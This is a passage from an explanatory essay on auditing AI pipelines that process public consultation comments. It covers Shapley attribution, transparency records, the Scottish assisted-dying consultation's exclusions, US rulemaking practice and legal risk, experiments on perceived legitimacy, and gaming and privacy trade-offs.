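*Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint gain between players in a game, resolve this by averaging. The auditor starts with every step on a neutral setting, switches them one by one to the settings the office really used, and notes how much the result changes each time. A step's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For step i out of n steps, that is

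φ(i) = sum over every set S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of steps in S, and v(S) is the result when those steps have their real settings and the others are neutral. In the example there are two orders, and whichever step comes second removes the point. Each step therefore gets half the blame. The values always add up to the total effect, and a step that never makes a difference gets zero.

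The exact calculation needs a run for every possible set of steps, or 2^n runs for n steps. Three steps need eight runs, ten need 1,024 and 20 need over a million. At £240 a run, ten steps would cost about £246,000. The usual shortcut is to sample orders of the steps at random. With ten steps, 50 random orders need at most 452 runs, because they all share the same start and end. If a step's effect varies between 0 and 10 points depending on the order, the standard error of its estimated value is at most about 0.7 points.

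When a pipeline has many steps, Shapley values are useful for finding the ones that need attention, but they are less useful for deciding what to do. If merging and the 5% rule each get half the blame, the city can't learn from those values that changing either one would fully restore the lost point. The values also depend on which settings the auditor calls neutral, and people can reasonably disagree about that. For a pipeline with three or four steps, a table of all the results is easier to explain and contains more information.

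### What to publish

An office should publish its counted unit, the raw and merged totals, its definitions of categories, whatever goes into its scores, what it excluded, and how far the result moves under other reasonable settings. The UK's algorithmic transparency records are the closest thing to an official model. DSIT published one for Consult in May 2025, when the tool was still in development:

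| Item | What the city might publish | The record for Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Counted unit | Submissions, one per person or organisation | Answers to each question, each with any number of themes |
| Raw and merged totals | 10,000 submissions, 4,001 distinct texts | None |
| Category definitions | How it told a small business from a homeowner | None for respondents |
| Score inputs | How it chose the 500 submissions to read | The steps, the model and a link to the code |
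| Excluded material | 6,000 template copies that nobody read in full | None, though it gives test results on judging relevance |
| Sensitivity range | Support for the limit from 38% to 75% | None, though it compares the labels with people's |

The record is much better than nothing. It describes six tasks in order, including one that sorts responses by whether they agree with the proposal before looking for themes, and states that the software judges answers relevant more readily than people do. But it covers the tool as a whole, and most of the missing items differ between consultations, so a department also needs a short note for each one. DSIT says the tool has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and leaves complaints to the departments. A respondent whose point was left out would need that note to know what to complain about.

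The totals and exclusions matter most when campaigns are involved. The Scottish Government's *Published responses* shows a simple way to report both. The government published one copy of a standard letter from a campaign by the group Right To Life, noted that it had received 2,934 copies, and treated amended letters separately.

A consultation on legalising assisted dying in Scotland is a more complicated case. Liam McArthur, a member of the Scottish Parliament, proposed the bill, and parliamentary staff analysed the responses in the Parliament's *Summary of Consultation Responses*. According to Humanists UK's *Scottish Parliament consultation shows strong support for assisted dying* (2022), 10,687 of 14,038 responses, or 76%, fully supported the proposal. But Care Not Killing's *Scottish consultation summary published* points out that this figure excludes 3,352 responses from Right To Life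 supporters. If all of those responses opposed the bill, counting them would reduce full support to 61%.

There is a majority either way, and people on both sides can check this because the summary disclosed the exclusion. Other questions are harder to settle. Right To Life UK says its supporters sent 3,526 submissions, and complains that the summary doesn't mention removing responses from people mobilised by Dignity in Dying, a group on the other side. Those people may have written their own letters, but only a published rule for exclusions could show whether the analysts treated both campaigns alike. Care Not Killing notes that professionals with experience of end-of-life care were almost evenly split even without the excluded responses. A table of the excluded responses by type of respondent would show how much the exclusion affected that result.

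When the Scottish Parliament later asked for views on the bill itself, people could fill in a short survey or answer detailed questions. The Parliament's *Assisted Dying for Terminally Ill Adults (Scotland) Bill* promised both routes "equal weighting in analysis". It is good to promise this in advance, but the phrase could mean that every response counts the same or that each route as a whole counts the same, and these are very different if one route attracts more people.

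FATE's *Assisted Dying for the Terminally Ill (Scotland) Bill*, from a group that supports the change, reports that 93% of the 7,122 detailed replies opposed the bill and that 73% came from outside Scotland. At most 7 in every 100 replies weren't opposed, and 27 in every 100 were Scottish, so at least 74% of the Scottish replies were opposed, even if every reply from outside Scotland was too. Location alone therefore can't explain the result. Who chose to reply better explains the contrast with the earlier 76% in favour.

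### US practice and the ACUS project

US agencies have to disclose that they use AI, but this doesn't necessarily reveal much about weights. According to Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, a 2022 law requires agencies to keep a public inventory of current and planned uses. One entry, HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, covers a proposal about Head Start, a programme for young children from low-income families. It lists the software's outputs as a spreadsheet of labelled comment segments and draft summaries by topic. Outsiders can at least learn from this where to look for hidden weights.

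Corcoran argues that agencies should draw on their experience with cost-benefit analysis by opening their methods to scrutiny and putting institutional checks on the software. The comparison is apt because analysts who estimate a rule's costs and benefits commonly report how their results change with their assumptions. An agency could likewise report how the sorting and ranking of its comments change with the assumptions behind them.

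ACUS may eventually recommend something like this. In April 2026 it advertised for consultants to study how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, including their use of contractors and AI. According to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026), the consultants will write a report, a committee will turn it into recommendations, and the full membership will discuss them in December 2027 or June 2028. The fee is capped at $25,000, which probably won't pay for many audits of real dockets.

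ACUS is also collecting public comments for the project until December 28, 2026, according to PRIA's *ACUS Assembly to Debate Four New Recommendations* (2026), a page on a site that summarises federal notices. The project description doesn't mention weights or counting rules. Respondents could usefully raise these topics, since ACUS's 2021 advice left open what agencies should do with the number of comments on each side.

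### Legal risk

Legal risk gives agencies their own reason to keep good records. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg story, reports that former federal officials think courts may overturn rules because of how agencies used AI. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposal, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Agencies must show reasoned decision-making, but Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, says it's generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports similar concerns that AI could make decisions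 harder to explain and defend.

According to Skerry's memo, a court might ask an agency to explain why and how the tool was designed, how staff prompted it, and how they checked its answers. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, so it has a reason to stress the difficulties. But an agency that kept records at the time could answer most of these questions without understanding how the model works internally.

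An audit could also show that a likely error wouldn't have changed the outcome. In the grant-rule docket, the label on a single letter may have changed reported support by a factor of five, and an agency that relied on that figure should want to know this before a judge asks about it. But courts care whether an agency answered significant points, not whether it got a percentage right. Missing a serious argument is therefore the more dangerous error, and the best way to check for it is to plant test points in a copy of the docket and see whether they reach the officials.

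An audit creates material that opponents can use, and an agency that finds a problem and ignores it may be worse off in court than one that never looked. This is a reason to audit before the final rule, while there is still time to go back to the comments.

### Does AI processing make a rule seem less legitimate?

*Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E‐Rulemaking* (Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments with Americans recruited online. Participants read a shortened version of a real proposal about who counts as a firearms dealer, and then read public comments on it. In the first experiment, some of the 149 participants saw only unique comments, while others saw many duplicates from both sides. The duplicates had no significant overall effect on how legitimate people thought the rule would be or on whether they intended to comment.

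The second experiment, with 250 people, also varied whether staff, AI or both filtered the comments. This made no significant difference on average to perceived legitimacy, trust in the agency or willingness to comment. How involved people felt in the issue of gun ownership was a better predictor. The most involved rated the rule's legitimacy at 3.9 out of 5 and the least involved at 3.1. These groups weren't randomly assigned, though, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

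The experiment was too small to support the researchers' conclusion that using AI doesn't change people's attitudes. With 80 to 90 people for each way of filtering, the margin of error for a difference in legitimacy is about 0.3 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also had 18 combinations of conditions and groups, and the researchers' own guideline of 20 people in each would have required 360 participants.

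More importantly, participants read only that AI helped to clean up offensive, duplicate or irrelevant comments, not that 6,000 signers would count as one. The experiments give some reason to think that merely mentioning AI won't cause outrage, but they don't show how people would react to the weights. A better test would be to show people a table like the city's and ask them whether the process was fair.

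### Gaming, privacy and the choice of groups

Disclosure can help people game the pipeline, but how much they gain depends on the weighting rule. If the city merges copies and every signer has a chatbot reword the template enough to escape merging, the signers' share of influence rises from 0.02% to 60%. If it counts people, rewording gains them nothing. An auditor can run this test before the consultation opens. An office that finds a large gain should first consider changing the rule.

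If the office reuses a threshold, publishing it only after comments close protects that consultation but not the next one. The office could instead publish a range, such as 0.7 to 0.9, and draw the exact value at random after the deadline. Campaigns could still write letters that differ enough to pass at 0.7. Settings for catching fabricated comments are harder to protect once public, so the office may have to show them to an outside auditor in confidence. Ordinary commenters would then have to trust the auditor.

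Privacy is a problem because an office can't measure a group's influence without knowing who belongs to it. DSIT notes that the old consultation data used in Consult's early tests contained no personal data. This protects respondents, but it also prevents anyone from using those data to check whether the tool treats disabled people's answers differently. That comparison was possible in the later benefits evaluation because it included information on whether respondents were disabled.

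Many checks need no personal data. Software can recognise template letters from their text, and organisations usually give their names. An auditor can also take 50 letters, rewrite each in the style of someone with limited English, and run both versions through a copy of the pipeline. If the report includes the points from 45 of the originals but only 35 of the rewritten letters, something is wrong. The test can't show how many real people write that way or whether the imitation is fair, so the office still needs some voluntary questions. If 30 wheelchair users answer and the software records the main point of 80% of them, the margin of error is about 14 points. A sample this small would reveal a severe problem but not a moderate one, and it would miss the people most worried about giving their details to the government.

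The hardest objection to answer is that choosing constituencies for an audit is itself a weighting choice. Suppose the city's auditor used only two groups, 9,000 individuals and 1,000 businesses and organisations. Merging the copies would then give individuals an effective weight of 0.83. This average would look like a mild disadvantage, but it would hide the difference between the signers, who would have almost no influence, and the homeowners, who would have two and a half times their proportionate share.

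An audit can deal with this more easily than a pipeline can, because a pipeline has to produce one result, while an audit can test many overlapping groups. Outsiders can also test groups of their own if the office publishes the data. However, testing more groups produces more false alarms. Even if the pipeline treats all groups alike, an auditor who tests 20 unrelated groups at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

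The auditor can also check for justified representation, which requires no list of groups. With 10,000 participants and 20 points in the report, at least one member of any group of 500 people who share a view must be represented. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) defines a stronger version, in which a single selected point of view must fully represent everyone in the group.

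Meeting the weaker standard may reduce quality very little in other respects. *Representative ranking for deliberation in the public sphere* applied the standard to Remesh comments about campus protests and found that it significantly improved representation without making the selection worse on other measures of quality. The standard works best for a list of selected statements. It is harder to apply to a prose summary, and *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) leaves such summaries out of its comparison.

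This check also weights the input, because it protects only large groups whose members agree on something. The city's 100 organisations could never reach 500, and neither could 50 wheelchair users. If the report omits a point made by a small group the auditor didn't name, the group's members can find out why only if the office publishes enough for them to run the test themselves.
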